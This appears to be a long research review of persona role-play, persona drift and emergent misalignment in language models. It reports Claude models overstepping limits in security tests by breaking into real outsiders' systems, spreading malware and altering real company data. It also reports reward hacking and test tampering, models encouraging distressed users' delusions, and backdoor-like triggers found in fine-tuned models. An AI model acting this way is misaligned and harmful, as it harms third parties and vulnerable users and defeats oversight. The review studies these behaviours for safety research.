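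The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style and broke character more often, especially in conversations about ordinary tasks. Their answers became more like those of the same models given no character, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. Every conversation was well within the length of text the model could process, so the character's description was still available to it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the description loses influence as the conversation grows. Larger models kept to their characters better, but they also gradually lost them.

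A language model judged most of these answers, and one of the researchers checked its judgments by rating 250 of them. Their agreement was 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This check makes the result more trustworthy than the villain scores.

If a model playing the attacker in a rehearsal slips out of character like this, it will be least realistic in the later stages, when a real intruder may be doing the most damage. Repeating the character's description during the exercise might help. The researchers propose giving the model the description along with only the parts of the earlier conversation that are relevant to the current question.

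They also tested how models in character responded to harmful requests from users. At first, these models complied more often than models without a character, but the difference shrank as the conversation went on. Lestat answered a question about causing pain in the first round and refused it 102 rounds later. The requests weren't part of a story, so this comes close to a test of leakage, but the model was still under instruction to play Lestat, so its answers count as behaviour in the role. The fading is also the opposite of the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured inside models, in which a model moves away from its default assistant persona.

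### Insults and moral opinions in character

Giving a language model a persona can easily make it produce crude hostility. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, collected more than 1.4 million texts by asking four Chinese models to say good, bad or toxic things about social groups. They used software to score each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with and without personas such as "a hateful person".

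When asked for something toxic, Qwen typically had a toxicity score about 9 times higher if it was playing a hateful person. Hunyuan refused more often, and even strongly negative personas usually raised its score by no more than about 30%. Ernie's score rose more than 40-fold for one persona, but it started near zero. A 40-fold rise from 0.01, for example, would only reach 0.4, which is below the middle of the scale.

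These results fit the villain benchmark. A model can insult people as soon as someone tells it to be nasty, but a scheming character also needs a plan and has to hide it.

Personas change moral opinions too. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 personas and asked each persona 30 questions from a standard morality questionnaire, answered on a scale from 0 to 5. The typical spread between personas was 0.66 points in the least susceptible model and 1.04 in the most susceptible, so personas changed every model's answers by a broadly similar amount.

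The models differed much more in consistency. When the researchers asked the same persona the same question ten times, the answers typically varied by about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for Grok 4. Costa and colleagues call this consistency moral robustness, but here it means that Claude gave each persona's answer more reliably, not that it resisted the personas. That would make Claude a steadier model of an adversary, though its answers could still differ from those of a real person who fits the description.

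The villain benchmark, the war games and both experiments measured only what models said in character. None removed the role and then tested the model on something else, so none can show whether the role leaks into the model's other behavior.

### An attacker's task with real victims

Playing an attacker can still cause harm outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The model's task in each test was to find a secret inside a fictional company's system. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

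Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its assigned target had shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its test, downloaded the real company's user data and altered some records. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the test but couldn't, and later broke into an outsider's system.

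These models carried out an attacker's task as themselves. No one had asked them to imitate a particular person or a villain, so the incidents reveal little about how faithfully a model can portray someone else, but they show how an exercise can harm outsiders when its boundaries fail.

In July, Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it considered the models' reasoning biased. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence in isolation classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often, but went ahead about as often as before. When told unambiguously that it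 had reached the public internet, it did not attack by its original route, but in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated alternative.

Opus 4.7 had recognised the company was real but assumed the test covered it. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. The rate fell to about 23% with a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero when the operator said so directly.

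The timing of an instruction mattered too. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Lestat's description had also lost influence as the conversation grew, but in that case the model returned to its usual behaviour, whereas here it continued the attack that made up the recent text.

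Anthropic later built simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. These rates may overstate the problem, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic also relied on language models to grade much of the evidence in its investigation, and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. Like Chupilkin's leaders, the Claude models behaved differently depending on what kind of test they seemed to be in, although the appearance of a simulation went with more harm here, while Chupilkin's sentence made models more restrained.

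Anthropic found that the models kept working on their assigned task, did not try to hide their actions and showed no sign of other goals, so none of this amounts to leakage. The models caused harm by performing that task recklessly against real targets.

Anthropic found similar recklessness outside security work. It gave models programming and data tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But the models had not played attackers first, so the role can't have caused this behaviour. A general tendency to persist with impossible tasks could explain both these results and the incidents. Anthropic suspects that this tendency comes from flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating. To find out whether playing an attacker makes a model more reckless, researchers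 would have to compare it with a copy that had spent the same time on harmless problems.

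## Persona drift: what changes inside a language model during a conversation

A language model has much less separating it from its roles than an actor does. An actor who plays a villain still has their own body, name and memories when the play ends. In a language model, the same weights produce both the helpful assistant and the attacker, and only the text in the model's context determines which one they produce.

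Lu and colleagues paired harmful questions with descriptions of characters who would willingly answer them, and tested three models on a sample of 1,100 pairs. The models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time without the character descriptions, and between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time with them.

A defender who tells a model to play an attacker relies on the same sensitivity to context. The danger is that the role might affect the model's later work in the same conversation, or that a model might leave its assistant persona without being asked.

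### Is the assistant one role among many?

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who has to understand everyone in the story, and the model's personas to the characters. An author can write a murderer without becoming one, but in this comparison the assistant is one of the characters, not the author.

Marks and colleagues also consider what the model itself might want. It might have alien goals of its own and use the assistant as a mask or, at the other extreme, be a neutral engine that runs characters and wants nothing. Philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to take on a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) distinguishes three positions: that the model really has the persona's mental states, that it simulates the persona, and that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. It defends the third position for the assistant.

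A LessWrong post, *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, objects that training makes the assistant more than one role among many. A model playing John F. Kennedy can't phone his wife or sign a cheque, and it knows programming languages he never saw. When a model plays the assistant, the users, code interpreters and memory files that the role implies are really there. The post argues that training in which a model acts and sees the results should therefore favour the assistant as an accurate description of the model. It responds to a Twitter debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the papers by Marks and by Lu and colleagues. Lindsey had said that whether training sets the assistant apart is an empirical question, and that a lot of evidence challenges the idea. According to the post, the current experiments are not particularly persuasive.

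Even if the objection is right, the protection it describes is weaker against some adversaries than others. The role of a hacker with a command line, or of a hostile AI that talks to users, also fits a model's surroundings, so it conflicts with the evidence much less than the role of Kennedy does.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the assistant does have a special status. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever result led to the task the assistant preferred, while the same model before assistant training usually gave each side about 50%. This resembles leakage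 in the safe direction, with the assistant's preferences affecting the user's words, though Marks and colleagues don't think it settles what the assistant is.

### How to find the assistant inside a model

*The Assistant Axis*, which Lu and colleagues published in January 2026, locates the assistant among a model's other characters. The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, so anyone can inspect their activations. The method works as follows:

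1. The researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered them 1,200 times as the default assistant.
3. Another language model judged whether each answer fully played the role, partly played it while still admitting to being an AI, or ignored it. The researchers discarded answers that ignored the role.
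4. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer of the network over all the words of the remaining answers. The result is a long list of numbers called a role vector.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played role vectors from the assistant's average. The difference is the assistant axis.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for the assistant and (1, 2) for the roles. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the assistant from the roles. An activation of (2, 7) would be at position 2 on the axis, closer to the roles' average of 1 than to the assistant's 5, and the 7 would not affect its position.

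The researchers also found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without labelling any of them as the assistant. In all three models, this direction was similar to the assistant axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, close to the assistant, while ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other.

In Qwen, the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler roles stood out along a direction other than the axis, one that the researchers tentatively describe as running from empathetic to blunt. The axis therefore doesn't measure villainy, and it captures only part of what a model computes, since all the directions that distinguish roles together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

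Something like the axis exists in a model before developers train it to be an assistant. When the researchers pushed the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B along it, the models were more likely to continue a text in the voice of a therapist or consultant. This supports the idea that developers build the assistant out of characters already present in the model.

### Pushing a model along the axis

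Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations while it writes. Lu and colleagues first tried this with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually played while still calling themselves AI systems. Steering away from the assistant made the models take on the roles more fully. Qwen, playing a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Very strong steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, poetic prose.

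Steering towards the assistant made the harmful characters much less effective. Llama had recommended vandalism and cyberattacks when it played an eco-extremist, but it suggested boycotts when steered. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful answers only slightly. This might mean that moving away from the assistant doesn't by itself make a model hostile, but the rates of harmful answers were already so high that they had little room to rise.

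### Which conversations cause drift

To measure persona drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users with backstories and topics to discuss. They gave the tested models no role to play. Each tested model held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The researchers repeated this with three different simulated users.

The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing conversations. They moved much further from it when users discussed emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness. This held for all three models and all three simulated users.

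| Messages that moved models away | Messages that kept models close |
|---|---|
| Demands that the model reflect on its own workings | Tasks with clear limits, such as writing a checklist |
| Questions about what an experience feels like to the model | Technical questions |
| Requests to write in a particular voice | Requests to edit a text |
| Disclosures of emotional distress | Practical how-to questions |

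Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. The meaning of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the change from its previous reply. A model may drift steadily mainly because the user keeps sending messages of the same kind. However, the analysis used only the latest message, so it doesn't rule out some additional effect from earlier turns.

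A request to write in an attacker's voice belongs in the left-hand column, while a request to analyse a specific attack is more like those in the right-hand column. In Gemma, "analyst" and "forecaster" were among the five roles closest to the assistant end. A defender could therefore probably keep a model closer to its default by asking for an analyst's forecast of the attacker than by asking it to play the attacker. Lu and colleagues did not compare the two, and a forecast might lose any realism that playing the attacker adds.

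### From distance to harm

Drift matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. Lu and colleagues gave models each of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 openings.

The further a model's first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Models near the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, harmfulness also depended on which character the model was playing. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

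A model's position therefore shows that it has moved away from the assistant persona, but not which character it has adopted. The experiment also doesn't test for leakage, because the model was still under instruction to play the demon when it was asked the harmful question.

In some of the most worrying conversations, the model was neither modelling an adversary nor pursuing an adversary's goals. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, which began to present itself as a special companion. It later failed to recognise signs of a crisis and encouraged the user's wish to withdraw from the world. In another, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind. Both models seem to have agreed with vulnerable users when they should have been more careful.

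A model that has drifted far from its assistant persona may also keep much of its view of the world. In the role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, the prompted model identified itself as the historical figure in every test, but its representation of truth barely changed. Nobody measured both distance from the assistant persona and the representation of truth in the same conversation, and adopting an adversary's goals would be a further change.

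### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant could make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore intervene only when an activation falls below a threshold on the axis, a method they call activation capping. The formula is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the assistant axis scaled to a length of 1, h·v is the activation's position on the axis, and τ (tau) is the threshold. In the two-number example, v is (1, 0). If τ is 4, the activation (2, 7) is 2 below the threshold, so the formula changes it to (4, 7). An activation of (5, 7) is already above the threshold and stays the same.

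To choose τ, the researchers recorded the positions of 912,000 answers and compared four thresholds. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that it was also close to the assistant's average. If so, capping adjusts many ordinary answers as well as unusual ones. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because capping a single layer had little effect.

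Harmful answers to the character prompts fell by nearly 60%. The models' overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised scores slightly. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, puts the reduction in harm at roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. A 60% reduction from the original rates of 65% to 88% would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts with harmful answers.

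Capping also conflicts with the purpose of modelling an adversary. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who sold inside information to investors. With capping, it still accepted the role, but refused customers' requests or directed them to ethical alternatives. A simulated attacker that does this is useless for a rehearsal. Capping would be more useful after the rehearsal, when the assistant returns to ordinary work.

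### Playing a character and writing about one

A defender could instead ask the model for a story about an attacker, rather than asking it to play one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that models process these two requests differently. They compared Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it wrote stories, and when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or manner.

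Of the features studied in a middle layer, the assistant shared 44 with the characters the model played, but only 7 with the stories. The characters kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added their own style and subject matter. By that layer, features that made the model behave more like the assistant were still active during role-play but absent from stories.

This could make role-play either riskier or safer than a story. An attacker the model plays has more in common with the assistant than one in a story does, so changes to one might affect the other more easily. But what they share might also limit what the character will do, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that models playing a character hold back where the character would not. We can't tell which from the experiment, because both models tested were small and none of the four characters was hostile.

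Danilov and colleagues also found features that were active during role-play and stories but usually not during ordinary answers, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. It sometimes appeared without role-play when a user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant then became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B did so over several turns. This is a second sign that distress can have some of the same effects as a request to role-play.

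### Drift in newer models and longer sessions

Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models, and their coding conversations were short. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions with AI coding tools, the longest of which had 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how much each answer sounded like a standard assistant, from 0 to 3. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

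Of 23 models tested on one coding session of 1,242 turns, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. Coding therefore doesn't always keep a model in its usual persona. The change was already present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily as the session continued.

The change was mild. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. Answers to direct questions about the model's identity hardly changed. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change didn't depend on one project's history.

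The measured size of the drift also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge scored Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 0.165 points lower after real work, but when five language models judged the answers, they disagreed about whether scores had fallen. Relative differences between models were more consistent across judges. An extension from September 2026 found a large drop of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, almost none for GPT-6, and something in between for Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models are not uniformly more stable.

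It is unclear whether this is the phenomenon Lu and colleagues found. Ding and colleagues measured how a model's answers sounded, not the positions of its internal activations, and steering a model along the one axis they tried did not restore its score.

### What remains after the role ends

Lu and colleagues came close to testing for after-effects with the insider-trading broker. They never told Qwen to stop playing him, but after several practical how-to questions its activations returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but when they then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated trials, so the how-to questions restored the assistant's behavior only some of the time. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that their models gradually lost the characters they were playing and returned to their default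 behavior.

To test the effect of past misconduct, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini and Grok conversation histories containing reckless advice, presented either as the model's own earlier answers or as a software tool's output, and then asked about unrelated subjects. With no further instruction, at most 4.8% of answers were misaligned. When the last message told the model to keep the same style and attitude, Gemini's rate rose by about 45 percentage points with either kind of history. Grok's rose to 35% after its own financial advice and 19% after its own sports advice, but stayed below 2% when the advice came from a tool.

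A hostile transcript thus had little effect until something prompted the model to continue it. Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect with a plain list of examples, which fits this pattern because the list ended with a blank for the model's next answer. A defender who has finished a rehearsal should avoid asking the model to continue it. An instruction from the operator can also help. When users told Gemini to follow the harmful examples, between 40% and 56% of its answers were misaligned. After the researchers added a system message describing the examples as untrusted evidence, none of 420 answers were misaligned. They did not test attacks designed to get around that message.

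Ding and colleagues gave models a short reminder that they are AI assistants without preferences, followed by an example of a correctly formatted answer. This restored assistant-like answers in nearly all the models they measured. On separate tests of output format, text with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well, so the reminder may act as a general interruption rather than correcting drift specifically.

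Summarising the conversation barely reduced the difference between real and meaningless text. Coding tools compress long sessions into summaries to save space, and Ding and colleagues examined 169 such events. The difference shrank by an average of only 0.03 points, when a complete reset should have removed all of it.

None of these researchers compared how a model behaves after playing an adversary with how a copy of it behaves after playing a gardener. Evidence from related cases suggests that the after-effects of a role are small in many models but depend heavily on the next request.

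Starting a new conversation with an empty context removes the effect, because these conversations don't change the model's weights. But an AI agent that keeps notes or memory files can carry text from the exercise into its next conversation, and a new conversation can't undo the effect if developers later train the model on the transcripts.

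## Training on hostile behaviour: when imitation changes the model itself

A defender who finds that a prompted model plays attackers badly could fine-tune it on records of real break-ins. This would probably improve the imitation, but the model might learn more from the records than how attackers behave, and starting a new conversation would not undo any side effects.

### Insecure code and the teaching control

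In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put the share of misaligned answers at 20%, rising to 65% when the questions contained cues that resembled a coding task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

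Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of comparison model, and neither became broadly misaligned. One kind learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the insecure answers, but the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching.

The answers in the teaching version were identical to the harmful ones, so the flawed code can't explain the change by itself. An assistant that slips flaws into a stranger's program looks malicious, while one that supplies them to a teacher on request is being helpful. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, reckless advice affected Gemini when presented as its own earlier answers but not when presented as documents to consult.

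A later test weakened this result for one model. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they added a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes to the same questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the same note, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code and was only 0.3% for GPT-4o trained on the teaching data. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had confined much of the misalignment to conversations that resembled the training data, rather than preventing it.

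### An inner villain or an inference about the writer

One explanation is that the model infers what sort of agent would write such answers and becomes more like that agent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) relates this to out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns something implied but never stated in its training data and applies it elsewhere.

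Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, while popular tastes caused none. The researchers suggest that the model treated the odd answers as a sign of ill intent. It may instead have learned to be contrary in general, and so to reject ethical norms as well as musical ones.

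A second explanation starts from the model's internals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The researchers then looked for the cause:

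1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, and measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most on questions that tend to bring out misalignment.
3. They steered the original model with each feature in turn, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

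The most powerful feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. How much its activity rose also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

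Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start with a trait, whereas OpenAI's researchers started with misaligned models and looked for what had changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract the vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

According to this second explanation, a model learns to portray villains from its early training text, and fine-tuning strengthens one of them because that makes the bad answers in the new data more likely, but the villain's other habits are strengthened too. Wang and colleagues' strongest evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader scores them. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, yet rewarding wrong answers was enough to misalign OpenAI's o3-mini. This suggests that the character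 was already in the model. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

The two explanations are compatible. An inference about the writer could determine which character training strengthens, and the features would be how the model stores the result. The features alone don't explain why a teacher's request makes such a difference.

Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm or satire and affected behaviour differently, so "villain" is too simple a description. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. The toxic persona also spoke like a comically evil character, whereas someone who plants security flaws would try to seem normal and would have no reason to praise Nazis. The model had picked up something closer to a stock villain than to the agent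 its training examples implied, much as models that play schemers in stories turn them into bullies.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent also deteriorates. It reports that repeated answers to the same question in the same role became less stable. If so, careless training on hostile behaviour could make a model both less safe and worse at imitating adversaries.

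Training a model to play a particular character seems to change it less deeply than training that causes emergent misalignment. In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, emergent misalignment changed the model's representation of truth more, even when both kinds of training used the same number of examples (4,000, then 7,000). They also compared the activation direction that separates true statements from false ones before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was about 0.97 after fine-tuning on a persona and 0.58 after emergent misalignment. But the characters were historical figures, not attackers, so the gap may reflect how hostile the examples were as much as whether they had a named speaker.

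### Whether more detail about a character increases the transfer

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, which includes a dataset of 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. One asks for a favourite composer, and the answer is Wagner. All 90 questions request an unusual answer format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples.

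Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on this mixture, behaved normally unless a question used the unusual format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in their tests, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Nobody had trained it to express Hitler's politics, but the biographical details were enough to identify him, and the model had already learned about his views.

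A simple calculation shows why such details might have little effect individually but a large effect together. Suppose a model considers a million characters equally likely, and each new fact fits the right one and a fifth of the others. The probability of the right character is only 0.06% after 4 facts, but 28% after 8 and 99.6% after 12, so a thirteenth would change little. A language model may not reason this way, and the result with 90 questions doesn't show how many the model needed. But if the effect depends on identifying the character, a few distinctive details could transfer more of the character than a thousand generic ones.

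Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether a consistent character matters more than bad content. They instructed a model to be evil, had it answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the answers. Both became much more misaligned than copies trained on Wang and colleagues' wrong advice, which were hardly misaligned. The models trained on the evil answers also kept their scores on a general knowledge test, while the copies' scores fell.

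Su and colleagues conclude that character drives emergent misalignment. But the evil answers they used were probably more openly malicious than the wrong advice, so the difference could be due to the amount of malice as well as its consistency. The evil character also carried over least to new subjects, while models trained to flatter users or invent facts showed those traits much more strongly.

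These findings are a problem for anyone who trains a model on a detailed profile of an adversary. The profile is useful because the model can combine it with what it has already learned about that kind of agent to predict behaviour the records don't cover. But the same process can also give the model traits that weren't in the data.

### Describing bad conduct and performing it

In all these experiments, the model learned to give the hostile or unusual answers itself. A defender might prefer to train a model on threat reports, which describe attackers in the third person.

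In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents claiming either that Anthropic's Claude often engages in reward hacking or that it never does. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. In a larger experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and devoted about 1% of the text to AI systems behaving badly, or well, in high-stakes situations. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

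| What the researchers measured | No added documents | Documents about bad conduct | Documents about good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, Hu and colleagues' largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Misaligned choices, other scenarios | 40% | 40% | 6% |

Descriptions can therefore make a model's behaviour better or worse. The harm was fairly small, though, and one of Hu and colleagues' models showed no increase. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, bad examples had no effect beyond the situations they described, but good examples carried over to new situations. Insecure code, by contrast, affected answers on almost any subject.

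More realistic assistant training eliminated nearly all the added deception and attempts to tamper with tests in Hu and colleagues' Haiku models. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems was less misaligned after later training than the one given no extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But some influence can stay hidden. When Hu and colleagues rewarded models for cheating, those previously trained on documents about reward hacking showed substantially more interest in reward than the others.

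Training a model on descriptions of an adversary looks safer than training it to act as one, but no experiment here compares the two directly. Hu and colleagues trained on about 150 million tokens of descriptive documents, which roughly doubled a low rate of reward hacking, while training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples made a fifth of its answers misaligned. The models and measures differed too much to calculate a meaningful ratio. Hu's documents were also about Claude or AI assistants in general, so the model could have treated them as descriptions of itself. That is more likely with a report on a hostile AI than with one on a ransomware gang.

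Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less than adding examples of good conduct. In Tice and colleagues' first set of scenarios, removing the text cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. Many of those examples described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so a model can learn what a hostile agent might do from text that doesn't endorse it.

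### Telling the model that the bad behaviour was requested

Inoculation prompting applies the lesson of the teaching control. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then remove it before people use the model. In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. Without the instruction, the resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did little to make it a general habit.

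The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked the same way on emergent misalignment, nearly eliminating it in three settings, including insecure code and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code failed, so the wording has to explain what is wrong with the answers.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model entirely on programming answers that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model produced more correct solutions after training than before. But the method is sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the method much less effective.

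According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train Claude. But Dubiński and colleagues' experiments show that inoculation can fail. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The resulting model seemed safe when given no instruction, but became misaligned when given harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions did not make the original model misaligned.

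The Hitler data gave a more extreme result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when tested without an instruction, but did so almost every time when given the training instruction. That is far more than the 31% for models trained without inoculation. Telling the models "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also make them call themselves Hitler.

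When a developer trains a model to play attackers on command and every hostile example begins with "play the attacker", that instruction acts as an inoculation prompt, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one. It should keep most of the hostility out of ordinary conversations. But an operator who later writes "never act like an attacker" might trigger the hostile behaviour by mistake.

Two changes to the training data reduced this problem. When given the instruction used in training, in an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding reasoning that explained why each answer was deliberately wrong lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Records of real attackers have neither advantage, because the model didn't write them and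 they rarely include the attackers' reasoning.

### Steering and retraining

Researchers can also steer a model during fine-tuning by adding the persona vector for an unwanted trait to its activations. Suppose the training examples would push the model 5 units towards "evil". If the researchers add those 5 units themselves, the weights don't have to change to provide them, and the added units disappear when the researchers stop steering.

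This needn't make the model worse at its task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on a question-answering test was 40.7% with ordinary training, 43.2% with inoculation and 48.9% with the strongest steering. The researchers did not expect this improvement and warn that it may be specific to their set-up. Steering a model after it has become misaligned seems less effective. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), such steering moderately reduced misalignment in a small Gemma model, but retraining on harmless examples reduced it more.

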